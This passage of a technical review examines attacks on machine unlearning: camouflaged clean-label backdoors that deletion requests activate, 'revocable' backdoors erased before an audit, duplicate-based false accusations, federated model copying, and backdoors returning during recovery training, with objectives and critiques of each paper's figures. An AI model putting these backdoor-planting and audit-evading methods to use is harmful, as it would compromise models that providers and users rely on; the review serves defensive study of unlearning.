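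The more serious obstacle is the amount of data the attacker needs. Even the attacker with the least data in these experiments holds a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 of 50,000 images) and asks for about 1,000 of them to be deleted. A large client in a small federated system might hold such a share, but a single contributor to a public dataset almost certainly would not.

### Strengthening a weak signal: UNCLEAN

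*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* presents UNCLEAN, short for "UNlearning-activated CLEAN backdoor attack". The attacker plants the trigger in some pictures of the target class and some pictures of other classes, all with correct labels. These conflicting examples leave the model with only a weak link between the trigger and the target class. The attacker then requests the deletion of trigger-free versions of pictures from the other classes. Unlearning is meant to weaken the link between the trigger and those classes while leaving the link to the target class.

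The attacker first trains a surrogate model and uses it to compute a trigger that pushes pictures towards the target class, restricted to the middle frequencies of the picture. The attacker also uses the surrogate to choose which pictures of other classes will carry the trigger, taking those whose internal representation in the network is least similar to the average for the target class.

The experiments tested five approximate unlearning methods on four image datasets, with about 5% of the training data poisoned. ASR was between 26.5% and 28.3% before unlearning and rose to between 88.2% and 93.4% after Fisher forgetting. It varied more across the other methods, from 47.6% with gradient ascent to 94.2% with boundary unlearning (which forgets data by shifting the borders between classes), both on MNIST.

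The choice of pictures was essential for hiding the backdoor. When the attacker planted the trigger in random pictures of other classes, ASR on CIFAR-10 was already 86.3% before unlearning and fell slightly afterwards. The computed trigger mattered less, since ASR still rose from 35.2% to 85.8% after unlearning when the attacker used a random pattern with well-chosen pictures. This makes it less likely that the attack works only because the trigger is an adversarial perturbation. However, the full attack had an ASR of 39.1% before unlearning in these tests and 28.3% in the main CIFAR-10 results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

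The results are hard to apply to a real service because the models were weak and the deletions seem to have covered something close to a whole class, which few contributors could plausibly request. Accuracy on retained data was only 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on STL-10, a collection of larger pictures. Fisher forgetting reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0% in all four collections, which would be right for a whole class but not for a selection of pictures from one. The paper's discussion also refers to planting the trigger in the target class and "a distant class", which suggests deletion on that scale.

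None of the five methods is exact, and there is reason to doubt that exact unlearning would activate the backdoor. If the provider deletes only the clean versions, the triggered pictures of other classes stay in the retain set. Retraining on these pictures still teaches the model not to associate the trigger with the target class, so the backdoor should remain largely suppressed. The attack seems to need an approximate method that also makes the model forget the triggered versions when it removes the clean ones.

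The paper also claims an improvement of more than 32% in ASR over the poisoning attack by Liu and colleagues, but the comparison is uneven. UNCLEAN used 5% poison. The ResNet-18 figures given for the older attack, a rise from 23.0% to 45.0%, are identical to those Liu and colleagues report for 0.5% poison and an attacker with a tenth of the data. The 64.8% given for it on VGG matches a result for their black-box attack without any poison. UNCLEAN reached 83.3% and 91.4% on the two networks, so the claimed 32 appears to be the average of the two differences. With 1% poison and half of the data, the older attack reached 86.3%.

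### Learning the trigger and the camouflage together

A July 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues also uses camouflage, but keeps every label correct and deletes only records that the attacker submitted. They train two networks, a trigger generator and a camouflage generator, that each take a picture and produce a faint pattern to add to it. The attacker filters out the high frequencies in both patterns, so that they look like soft shading instead of speckle, and slightly blurs the finished pictures.

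To make a poisoned sample, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of the target class. To make a camouflage sample, the attacker takes a picture of another class, adds its trigger, and then uses the camouflage generator to add a second pattern. In the main experiments, poisoned samples make up 1% of the training data (500 pictures on CIFAR-10) and camouflage samples make up 3% (1,500 pictures). The attacker later requests the deletion of 250 camouflage samples, a sixth of them.

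#### The simulated loop

The trigger has to fail before the deletion and work after it, so the attacker needs to know how both models will respond. Zhao and colleagues simulate them on a surrogate, in repeated rounds:

1. The attacker uses the current generators to produce the poisoned and camouflage samples and mixes them with clean data.
2. The attacker continues training the surrogate on this mixture, which gives a simulated model from before the deletion.
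3. The attacker unlearns some of the camouflage samples, which gives a simulated model from after the deletion.
4. The attacker tests new triggered pictures on both models and adjusts the two generators.

Write $B(x)$ for a picture with its trigger, $\theta^*$ for the surrogate before unlearning, $\theta_u$ for the surrogate after it and $\theta_c$ for a model trained on clean data only. The trigger generator learns to minimise the average of

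$$\ell\big((B(x),y),\theta^*\big) + 2\,\ell\big((B(x),y_t),\theta_u\big) + 0.8\,\ell\big((B(x),y),\theta_c\big) + 0.02\,\|B(x)-x\|^2.$$

The term with $\theta^*$ keeps the backdoor inactive before the deletion, and the term with $\theta_u$ activates it afterwards. The term with $\theta_c$ discourages patterns that would fool a clean model, and the last term keeps the trigger faint. The camouflage generator mainly learns to oppose the trigger's gradient, as described in the formal analysis. It also has to keep its patterns faint and produce images that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

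In step 4, the attacker treats both simulated models as fixed. Changing the trigger would also change the model trained on it, but the attacker ignores this effect when updating the trigger and accounts for it only in the next round of training. Calculating the effect exactly would require tracing gradients back through an entire training run.

#### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues compare their attack with *UBA-Inf*, two versions of UNCLEAN, and Sleeper Agent. UBA-Inf uses influence estimates to craft its camouflage, while Sleeper Agent is an ordinary clean-label backdoor with no camouflage of its own. Each cell gives ASR before and after unlearning, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

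| Attack | SISA, 2 shards | PUMA | First-order update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.91% to 89.01% (+80.10) | 13.74% to 86.99% (+73.25) | 12.67% to 87.87% (+75.20) |
| *UBA-Inf* | 14.69% to 89.32% (+74.63) | 17.36% to 84.16% (+66.80) | 17.36% to 54.09% (+36.73) |
| UNCLEAN, original requests | 14.28% to 83.49% (+69.21) | 22.84% to 47.43% (+24.59) | 22.84% to 41.65% (+18.81) |
| UNCLEAN, training records only | 15.78% to 76.73% (+60.95) | 21.28% to 52.29% (+31.01) | 21.28% to 39.45% (+18.17) |
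| Sleeper Agent with added camouflage | 37.63% to 99.40% (+61.77) | 42.81% to 67.63% (+24.82) | 42.81% to 62.46% (+19.65) |

The ranking under SISA depends on the measure. Sleeper Agent clearly has the highest ASR after unlearning, and *UBA-Inf* beats the new attack by 0.31 points, a negligible difference over three runs. The new attack has the largest ASR gain, while Sleeper Agent's is the fourth largest. An attacker who expects the provider to test the model before release should care about the gain, or at least about a low ASR before unlearning. An attacker who expects no such test would do better with Sleeper Agent, and would not need a deletion request if a moderate ASR were enough.

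With PUMA and the first-order update, the new attack scores highest on both measures. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it has the largest gain with all three unlearning methods, but *UBA-Inf* has a higher final ASR under SISA and PUMA.

The competing attacks had disadvantages in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves and adapted each one to their rules. They gave *UBA-Inf* a clean-label trigger, for which Huang and colleagues had used a budget of 7% of the training data on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues say that all methods shared the same experimental settings. *UBA-Inf* reached 54.09% here with the first-order update, compared with 83.60% in its original paper, which used a patch trigger that requires wrong labels. For Sleeper Agent, they made the camouflage by adding random noise to triggered pictures. The new attack is also prepared using a simulated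 unlearning method, and Zhao and colleagues found that it generally worked best when the provider used the same one. The table therefore supports the claim that their attack is the strongest under these rules, but not that it is stronger than *UBA-Inf* in general.

#### Damage from unlearning

Zhao and colleagues' full set of controls helps explain the loss of benign accuracy mentioned earlier. In each control, they used the first-order update to unlearn the same number of other pictures.

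| Model | Pictures unlearned | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy before | Benign accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | Random clean pictures | 3.93% | 7.29% | 93.68% | 86.29% |
| Poison, no camouflage | Random clean pictures | 60.72% | 83.64% | 92.49% | 85.65% |
| Poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage | 12.67% | 36.78% | 93.35% | 86.84% |
| Poison and camouflage | Camouflage samples | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |

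The never-poisoned model lost 7.39 points of accuracy when it forgot random pictures, so most of the full attack's 10.11-point loss comes from the unlearning method rather than the attack. This damage alone doesn't explain the attack's success, since the clean model's ASR was only 7.29% after a similar loss of accuracy. The settings may be unrealistic, however, because a provider who loses more than seven points of accuracy by deleting 0.5% of the training data would probably choose a lower unlearning rate. With the first-order update, *UBA-Inf* became less effective when the rate was low enough to preserve accuracy.

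The poisoned model without camouflage had an ASR of about 61%. If deletion only lifted the camouflage's suppression of the backdoor, this should be roughly the upper limit. Yet ASR reached 87.87% after the attacker deleted just a sixth of the camouflage. The first-order update itself appears to strengthen an existing backdoor, since unlearning random clean pictures raised ASR by 22.92 points on the model without camouflage (same row of the table). The final ASR therefore combines this effect with the loss of camouflage, and a retrained model might well have a much lower ASR.

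That makes the SISA result puzzling. SISA retrains on the remaining data, which still include 1,250 camouflage samples. In a separate test without shards, Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of camouflage from the start:

| Camouflage samples | ASR before unlearning | ASR after first-order update |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 35.08% | 79.64% |
| 500 | 30.77% | 83.07% |
| 1,000 | 21.84% | 85.62% |
| 1,500 | 12.67% | 87.87% |

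A model trained with 1,250 camouflage samples should therefore have an ASR between 12.67% and 21.84%, and even with 250 samples the ASR was only 35.08%. Under SISA, however, the ASR was 89.01%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, though part of it may come from the use of two shards or from the generators they optimised separately for SISA. Without an explanation, the result is weak evidence that this attack works against exact unlearning.

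#### What each component contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the camouflage generator, ASR was 61.74% before unlearning and 69.41% after, a gain of only 7.67 points. This confirms that the trigger alone does not stay hidden. They do not state which pictures they unlearned in this test. Benign accuracy barely changed, from 93.20% to 92.50%, whereas in the control above, on what should be a similar model, it fell by almost seven points and ASR rose to 83.64%. The two tests must have differed, so the small gain is hard to interpret.

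With the camouflage kept but without the two terms that make it oppose the trigger, unlearning raised ASR from 25.48% to 63.76%. Without the term that rewards the trigger for working after unlearning, ASR rose from 23.48% to 73.76%. Both versions hide and activate the backdoor less well than the full method, but the increases are still large, so much of the effect may come from placing triggered pictures with correct labels in the training set, as in the simpler attacks of the previous section.

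### Which records an attacker may delete

Zhao and colleagues object that UNCLEAN's forget set is not limited to records the attacker submitted. If the attacker uploaded a picture with a trigger and then requests deletion of the same picture without the trigger, the service either has no matching record or has one that belongs to someone else.

The objection is reasonable, but *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* is not clear enough to settle it. The paper's training objective has one term for the clean data and separate terms for the triggered pictures, so the clean versions may also have been in the training set. If so, the deletion request covers real training records, and the attacker would need to have submitted both versions of each picture. The paper's assumptions about the attacker also vary. In one passage, the attacker has access to the clean training set, and in another, the attacker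 controls a single source with partial data.

To correct the problem, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of UNCLEAN that deletes only pictures used in training, with the same number of deletions as their own attack. On CIFAR-10, ASR after unlearning fell by 6.76 points under SISA and 2.20 under the first-order update, but rose by 4.86 under PUMA. On ImageNet-10, it rose under the first-order update and slightly under SISA, but fell under PUMA. The restriction therefore does not seem to explain why UNCLEAN did worse than the new attack in this comparison. The original version is also hard to interpret under SISA, which deletes a record by retraining the shard that contains it, because a picture that was never in the training set has no shard.

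Liu and colleagues' attack uses both correct labels and valid deletion requests. They plant their trigger only in pictures of the target class, keep the labels, and select deletions from the attacker's own contributions. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless group this work with attacks that generally rely on wrong labels, and present their own study as the one that combines the two conditions. They also leave the attack out of their comparison, although it would have been a natural rival. Its main weakness by the newer study's standards is an ASR of 23.0% to 37.4% before unlearning.

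### Backdoors that the attacker deletes after use

An attacker may also want a deletion request to remove a backdoor. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "revocable" backdoor that is active as soon as the model is trained. The attacker uses it and then requests the deletion of some poisoned samples, perhaps shortly before an audit, so that an investigator finds a model that behaves normally. In this case, a low ASR after unlearning means the attacker has succeeded. Song and Zhao also worked on the July 2026 study, which uses a similar method. Both train a trigger generator by simulating training and unlearning.

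The generator has two main aims, which conflict. The trigger should work on the surrogate before unlearning and fail on it afterwards, but a stronger backdoor is usually harder to remove. Let $g_b$ be the gradient that improves the attack and $g_u$ the gradient that improves its removal. When the two point in opposing directions, so that $\langle g_b, g_u\rangle < 0$, Song and colleagues replace $g_u$ with

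$$g_u - 0.6\,\frac{\langle g_b, g_u\rangle}{\|g_b\|^2}\, g_b.$$

This removes 60% of the part of $g_u$ that works against the attack. They also use the same pictures as poison and the same pictures for deletion throughout the simulation to make the updates more stable.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data (roughly 2,500 pictures), all with correct labels, and then had 250 of the poisoned pictures deleted. Song and colleagues carried out the deletions with the first-order update and with UnrollSGD, an approximate method that estimates and reverses the training steps caused by the deleted data.

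| Trigger optimised for | Provider's unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy before | Benign accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order update | First-order update | 98.36% | 25.12% | 94.34% | 90.05% |
| First-order update | UnrollSGD | 98.36% | 4.42% | 94.34% | 82.93% |
| UnrollSGD | First-order update | 97.33% | 12.93% | 94.21% | 91.03% |
| UnrollSGD | UnrollSGD | 97.33% | 0.11% | 94.21% | 83.29% |

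The claim that the attacker can thoroughly erase the backdoor holds better for UnrollSGD than for the first-order update, after which the trigger still worked on 12.93% to 25.12% of pictures. But UnrollSGD reduced accuracy by about 11 points, a drop that might itself prompt an investigation. Unlearning also weakened backdoors not designed to be revocable. The success rate of COMBAT, another clean-label attack, fell from 98.53% to 45.97% with the first-order update and to 17.56% with UnrollSGD. Song and colleagues do not report what happens when the provider unlearns 250 ordinary pictures, so it is unclear how much of the fall depends on deleting poison.

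Adding the term that rewards removal, without the measures against conflicting gradients, made the backdoor harder to remove. ASR after the first-order update was 32.52% without the term and 68.60% with the term but without those measures. With the full method it was 25.12%, only 7.40 points lower than without the term.

Exact unlearning would probably defeat the attacker's purpose. About 2,250 poisoned pictures, or 4.5% of the training data, remain after the deletion. In a separate test, 3% poison was enough for an ASR of 89.93%, so a model retrained on the remaining data should still have a strong backdoor. The ASR is low only because the approximate method removes much more than the influence of the 250 pictures. The effect may also be temporary, since the provider still has the other poisoned pictures and training a new model on them would restore the backdoor. An investigator who examined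 the training data as well as the model could find these pictures, although their faint triggers and correct labels would make this difficult.

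## Experiments with copied and re-added data

Researchers generally use narrower terms than "re-insertion". "Duplication" means that the training set contains a second copy of the deleted data, and "relearning" means that further training brings deleted material back. In federated learning, "model reverting" means that an unlearned model drifts back towards its earlier state while the remaining clients continue to train it.

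If the training set already contained a copy of the deleted data before the deletion request, the retrained reference model still learns from that copy. It has not seen data that someone adds after the deletion, so the two cases need different tests.

### Copying someone else's pictures

Ye and colleagues tested the duplication attack outlined in the formal analysis, in which the attacker asks a model owner to delete copies of a victim's records and then accuses the owner of ignoring the request. The attacker could get the copies into the training data by adding them to a public data set and waiting for the owner to use it.

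Exact copies are easy to find, so Ye and colleagues also made near-duplicates, which look different from the originals but have similar features (the internal values that a network computes from a picture). They trained an autoencoder, a network that takes in a picture and outputs a new version of it, to minimise

$$\|E(x_A) - E(x_V)\|_1 - \lambda \|x_A - x_V\|_1.$$

Here $x_V$ is the victim's picture, $x_A$ is the altered copy, and $E$ extracts features using a public classifier. The left-hand term keeps the two pictures' features similar, the other term rewards differences between their pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The owner's duplicate filter, which also compares features but uses a different public network, caught about half of the near-duplicates.

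The experiments test exact and near copies, each with and without the filter. In the main tests, the owner refuses a deletion request if they recognise its records as duplicates. With exact copies and the filter, the model therefore never changes, and its results are the same as before the request.

### The backdoor test on CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues used a backdoor to check for deletion, much as contributors do in the verification schemes described earlier. They planted the same trigger in the attacker's copies and the victim's originals, trained a small convolutional network, and then deleted 600 copies. Their attack success rate is the share of these triggered training pictures that the model assigns to the target class, so it doesn't measure how well the trigger works on new pictures.

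| Unlearning method and condition | Test accuracy | ASR on victim's originals | ASR on deleted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 68.62% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Full retraining | 69.65% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| Fisher forgetting, exact copies, no filter | 68.64% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Fisher forgetting, near copies, no filter | 69.01% | 100% | 99.78% |
| Fisher forgetting, near copies, filter | 69.01% | 99.95% | 99.86% |
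| Relabelling, exact copies, no filter | 11.77% | 79.30% | 1.14% |
| Relabelling, near copies, no filter | 11.34% | 99.98% | 9.34% |
| Relabelling, near copies, filter | 12.88% | 99.90% | 6.68% |
| Either approximate method, exact copies, filter | 68.62% | 99.98% | 99.98% |

For full retraining, the paper's text gives an ASR of 99.6% and its table gives 99.96%. With either figure, the trigger still works on nearly every deleted copy. Fisher forgetting gives almost the same result. Relabelling has an ASR of only 1.14% for exact copies, but this is because it breaks the model, leaving test accuracy close to chance.

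The relabelling result for exact copies is also puzzling. The rates on originals and copies differ by 78 points, although a trained classifier should give identical pictures the same answer. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the pictures may not have been quite identical in this test.

No unlearning took place in the last row, because the owner refused to delete anything. Ye and colleagues describe the 99.98% as a failure of Fisher forgetting and relabelling under de-duplication, which is less accurate. Under this policy the owner stops the attack, but would also turn away an honest contributor who happened to submit the same picture as someone else.

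### What accuracy shows

Ye and colleagues repeated the test without relying on the trigger, measuring how many of the deleted pictures the model still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the deleted copies fell from 85.8% to 72.2% after full retraining, which was still 4.4 points above the 67.8% on the test set. They attribute this gap mainly to memorisation of the originals. The table does not show whether the copies were exact, but they were presumably near-duplicates, because the retrained model classified 86.5% of the originals correctly.

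By this measure, retraining removed most of the model's advantage on the copies. When Ye and colleagues deleted 2,000 copies instead of 600, the gap disappeared. Accuracy was 67.8% on the deleted copies and 68.0% on the test set, so an attacker would have had no evidence for an accusation. With ResNet, a larger network, accuracy after retraining was 87.2% on deleted CIFAR-10 copies and 80.7% on the test set. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 100% and 94.4%. The strength of the attacker's evidence therefore depends considerably on the network, the data and the number of copies.

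Ye and colleagues also tried two countermeasures that dispose of the originals. In one, the owner unlearns both the copies and their detected originals. In the other, the owner removes the detected originals from the training set and unlearns the copies. The two gave very similar results. These are the figures for unlearning both, where accuracy on the copies was 84.1% beforehand:

| Unlearning method | Originals detected | Accuracy on deleted copies | Test accuracy |
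|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | About half | 75.9% | 68.8% |
| Full retraining | All | 69.5% | 67.7% |
| Fisher forgetting | All | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Relabelling | All | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Relabelling, then fine-tuning | All | 75.6% | 65.6% |

These results help separate the effect of the copies from failures of the unlearning method. When retraining excludes every original, the model is about as accurate on the deleted pictures as on any others. Fisher forgetting leaves accuracy almost unchanged, even though no copies remain that could explain this result. Its failure in these experiments seems to come from the method or its settings, so the high ASR in the backdoor test is weak evidence about the effect of duplication.

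The owner fine-tunes the model on the remaining data, which in this condition contain neither the copies nor the originals. This repairs most of the damage from relabelling, but accuracy on the deleted pictures rises again, to 75.6%, ten percentage points above test accuracy.

### A failed deletion or a badly specified request?

The request covered only the copies, so the retrained model learned the same backdoor from the originals, which carried the same trigger. As the formal argument about copies implies, the 99.96% attack success rate therefore does not show that retraining failed.

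The test also gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. An outsider can copy a victim's pictures but normally can't add a trigger to the originals. If only the copies carried the trigger, full retraining would presumably remove the backdoor. To reproduce the result, the attacker would have to contribute both triggered sets and then ask the owner to delete only one. A provider who learned this could reasonably say that the attacker had kept the backdoor in place.

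Whether the owner should have done more depends on whether the request was to delete a particular file or to remove a person's data wherever they occur. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) makes the model manager responsible for ensuring that all of the requester's data are forgotten. It also notes that unlearning research usually assumes, often implicitly, that the forgotten and retained data have no known dependencies. Duplicates violate this assumption.

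Suppose a woman asks a service to remove her photograph, but a stranger has uploaded the same photograph from another account. If the provider deletes only her file, it has met the narrow request to delete that file but not the broader request to remove every copy. She has a real complaint if the model still recognises the photograph, even though the unlearning algorithm correctly removed the data the provider specified.

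In Ye and colleagues' attack, the pictures belong to the victim, who has not asked for anything. The attacker has no obvious claim to have the originals removed under either reading. The false accusation could still damage the owner's reputation, because someone who can only query the model cannot tell whether a removal request was ignored or a legitimate copy remains. The attack therefore exposes a weakness in verification schemes that rely only on the model's behaviour.

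### De-duplication can bring an excluded copy in

Removing duplicates before training can let withdrawn content back into the training set even without an attacker, although it seems simpler than refusing requests afterwards. If two people submit the same picture, the provider trains on one copy and excludes the other. When the contributor of the first copy withdraws it, the second is no longer a duplicate, so a provider who repeats deduplication and training on the remaining data will train on the same picture again.

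Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, distinguish two possible aims for the provider. If $C$ is the rule that selects training records from the raw collection $D$, the provider could aim for either

$$A(C(D \setminus D_f)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad A(C(D) \setminus D_f).$$

To build the model on the left, the provider deletes the requested records, selects again from the remaining data and then trains. To build the model on the right, the provider deletes the requested records from the old selection without reconsidering the records it had excluded. Both models omit the requested records, but only the left-hand model is the one the provider would have built if it had never received them.

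The rule excludes any record that is similar to an earlier one, even if that earlier record is itself excluded. Suppose records $a$, $b$ and $c$ come in that order, and $b$ is similar to both $a$ and $c$, but $a$ and $c$ are not similar to each other. The provider then trains only on $a$. Deleting $b$ adds $c$ to the training set, even though $b$ was never in it.

Jayraj and colleagues found the same effect in real data. In 1,001 records from AskUbuntu, a question-and-answer site, deleting an initially excluded record caused another to be selected at 13 of 51 similarity cutoffs. They did not measure the effect on a model's performance, because two checks of their similarity measure failed. The result shows that a deletion can change which records are selected, but not how often this would visibly change a model.

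To select again, the provider also needs to keep some information about excluded records. An excluded record can enter training only after all the earlier records that block it are gone. If the provider has promised to support at most three more deletions, it can safely discard a record that four earlier records still block, but it may still need one blocked by three or fewer. Promising to support more deletions can therefore require the provider to keep more data that it has never used.

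### Copying a whole model

Ye and colleagues describe a federated learning attack in which a malicious client copies the model instead of the data. In every round, the client sends the server's global model back as if it were the result of local training. To get past a filter, the client can instead train and send a second network with different parameters that imitates the global model's outputs and some of its internal values. After training ends, the client asks the server to forget all of its contributions.

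The attack aims to destroy the global model. Ye and colleagues tested full retraining and gradient ascent. The table gives test accuracy. FaceScrub is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Unlearning method and condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 98.18% | 62.77% | 88.87% |
| Full retraining | 97.82% | 58.75% | 86.78% |
| Gradient ascent, exact copies, no filter | 18.46% | 10.01% | 17.42% |
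| Gradient ascent, exact copies, filter | 98.11% | 61.68% | 87.89% |
| Gradient ascent, near copies, no filter | 39.38% | 9.98% | 35.73% |
| Gradient ascent, near copies, filter | 43.10% | 10.24% | 40.25% |

Full retraining withstands the attack because the server trains again without the malicious client. The filter works against exact copies, where the server refuses the request, but hardly helps against near copies. Ye and colleagues argue that the collapse occurs because forgetting copies of the global model amounts to forgetting the model itself.

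Gradient ascent can do similar damage when no client has copied data. In *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the same published method on a departing client that had trained normally on its own data, some of it poisoned. With CIFAR-10 spread evenly among ten clients, accuracy for the remaining clients fell from 73.1% to 27.1%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 89.8% to 10.5%. The settings differ from those of Ye and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that gradient ascent caused much of the collapse Ye and colleagues saw. To isolate the effect of copying, Ye and colleagues would have needed to unlearn an honest client in their own system.

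The damage may also be temporary. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, further training by the remaining clients brought accuracy back to 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 89.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

Ye and colleagues ran a third version of the attack in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in simulated environments. The attacker contributes a copy of a victim's environment and asks the owner to make the agent forget it. One approximate method does this by training the agent to perform worse in the attacker's copy. This reduced the agent's average reward in the victim's environment from 53.55 to 42.21 with an exact copy and to 47.55 with a near copy, compared with 51.53 after full retraining. The approximate method therefore harms the victim by making the agent forget too much, whereas the attacker in the picture experiments complains that the model has forgotten too little.

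### Forgotten behaviour that returns during recovery

After an unlearning step, servers often let the remaining clients continue training to recover lost accuracy, but this can also undo the deletion. Pan and colleagues found that a forgotten backdoor could return during this training even though the departed client never sent its data again. They call this model reverting.

Their explanation is that many unlearning methods leave the model close to its original parameters. The original model was a good solution for the remaining clients too, so as they train to lower their own loss, they may move the model back towards it and restore the backdoor along with the lost accuracy.

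To test this, they planted a backdoor through one of ten clients, unlearned that client and trained further with the other nine. On CIFAR-10, with each client holding half of the classes, the original model had an ASR of 75.4% and an accuracy of 65.8% for the remaining clients.

| Unlearning method | ASR after unlearning | ASR after recovery | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after recovery |
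|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecovery | 10.2% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 64.3% |
| EWCSGA | 0.0% | 59.2% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| FUPGA | 0.0% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 65.8% |
| MoDe | 6.6% | 3.5% | 19.9% | 58.2% |
| FedOSD | 0.0% | 1.6% | 60.2% | 65.9% |

FedRecovery relies on stored gradients from the original training, EWCSGA and FUPGA are forms of gradient ascent, and MoDe retrains a second model to guide the unlearning. FedOSD is Pan and colleagues' own method. With both forms of gradient ascent, the backdoor appeared to be completely removed after the unlearning step, but it worked on about 60% of triggered pictures after recovery. A server operator who measured ASR only after the unlearning step would have missed its return.

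Full retraining gave an ASR of only 0.9%, so the remaining clients' data do not create the backdoor by themselves. No deleted data have returned, although the effect looks like re-insertion from outside. The unlearning method had hidden the backdoor without fully removing it. Reverting also depends on how strong the backdoor was originally. When Pan and colleagues used 50 clients instead of ten, the original ASR was only 8.5%, and none of the methods exceeded 7.5% after recovery.

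#### How FedOSD limits reverting

FedOSD starts by replacing gradient ascent with a loss that has a lower limit. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of a record to be forgotten, the departing client minimises

$$-\log(1 - p/2).$$

This loss falls to zero as $p$ falls to zero. The ordinary loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as gradient ascent pushes $p$ towards zero, which can make the updates explode. The server then chooses an update that is as close as possible to the direction that makes the model forget, while staying at right angles to the remaining clients' gradients. Because of this constraint, a small step has little immediate effect on those clients' loss.

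During recovery, FedOSD prevents the clients from moving back towards the original parameters, $\theta^*$. Let $\theta$ be the current parameters and $g_i$ the gradient from client $i$. A training step along $-g_i$ brings the model closer to $\theta^*$ if $\langle g_i, \theta - \theta^* \rangle > 0$. In that case, the client replaces its gradient with

$$g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, \theta - \theta^* \rangle}{\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2}(\theta - \theta^*),$$

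rescaled to its former length. The part that points back to the old model disappears, and the client can still improve accuracy in other directions.

When Pan and colleagues left this correction out, ASR after recovery was 34.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.4% and 2.1% when they used it. Accuracy hardly changed in these tests. However, the correction requires the clients to keep or receive the original model, which still carries the deleted client's influence. This is a drawback if the deletion is meant to protect privacy, because anyone with both models can compare them.

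#### FedCARE

*FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) further restricts training after unlearning. The remaining clients freeze the layers that compute a picture's features and train only the final layer, which turns those features into a class. The server then removes any part of the combined update that would move the final layer back towards its old parameters.

They tested each safeguard on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and unevenly distributed data:

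| Recovery procedure | ASR after recovery |
|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 45.77% |
| Server-side correction only | 29.60% |
| Frozen feature layers only | 20.71% |
| Both safeguards | 0% |

The paper's text gives 36.60% instead of 29.60% for the server-side correction, but the order is the same either way. Both safeguards seem to be necessary, though they may not be sufficient. FedCARE also trains a generator of artificial images to protect general knowledge while the model unlearns. When Li and colleagues changed only the type of normalisation inside this generator, ASR was 33.50%. A poorly executed unlearning step can apparently leave a backdoor that careful recovery doesn't remove.

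FedOSD also reached an ASR of 0% in Li and colleagues' comparison, with almost the same test accuracy. FedCARE's advantage is mainly speed, as it took 200 seconds, compared with 479 for FedOSD and 7,892 for full retraining. Neither paper's recovery experiments include a client who tries to restore the backdoor. A dishonest client could ignore the instruction to freeze its feature layers or train on the deleted data again, so an ASR of 0% with cooperative clients does not guarantee the same result with an attacker.

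### Relearning in image classifiers

Deleted knowledge can also return in a centrally trained model. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that a small update to a classifier's final layer, made without the original training data, can sometimes restore a forgotten class while barely changing accuracy on the other classes. This suggests that the unlearning method changed the final decision but left features that still separate the forgotten class from the rest.

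The paper combines the recovery of the forgotten class and the stability of the other classes into a relearning score. A high score is a reason for concern, but it needs to be compared with the retrained model's score, because a network that has never seen cats could still learn to recognise them quickly if it already detects fur and ears in dogs.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes a related attack on models that recognise people's faces. After one strong unlearning method had removed a person from the model, a little further training substantially raised its accuracy on that person. Maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction showed a renewed focus on the eyes, nose and mouth. The paper's own unlearning method allowed only limited recovery.

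Later deletion requests may have a similar effect. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) considers a provider who processes one request after another. Unlearning a second set of pictures can make the model correctly classify pictures from the first set again, which the paper calls forgetting reversal. The provider may not notice, because the first set is no longer available for testing.

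The experiments closest to re-adding deleted records train an unlearned classifier on the forget set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how quickly this restores the forgotten data, using several step sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The proposed method is designed to slow relearning. But a longer delay does not necessarily mean better unlearning, since a model that relearns much more slowly than the reference, a model retrained without the forget set, also differs from it.

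*UNO* (2025) shows why that comparison is needed. It reports that, after the same short training on forgotten examples, every unlearned image generator produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained one on MNIST, but more on CelebA, a collection of faces. Each result comes from a single run and 128 generated pictures, so the size of the differences is uncertain. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning a language model on separate, harmless data can bring forgotten content back.

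### Uploading deleted records again

A more direct attack would be to upload the deleted records again to a service that keeps training its model. A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no experiment on this attack. The search did not cover news reports or companies' own documents, so it does not rule out such a test or a real incident. In a related continual-training experiment by Huang and colleagues, the attacker requests a deletion but never uploads the deleted records again.

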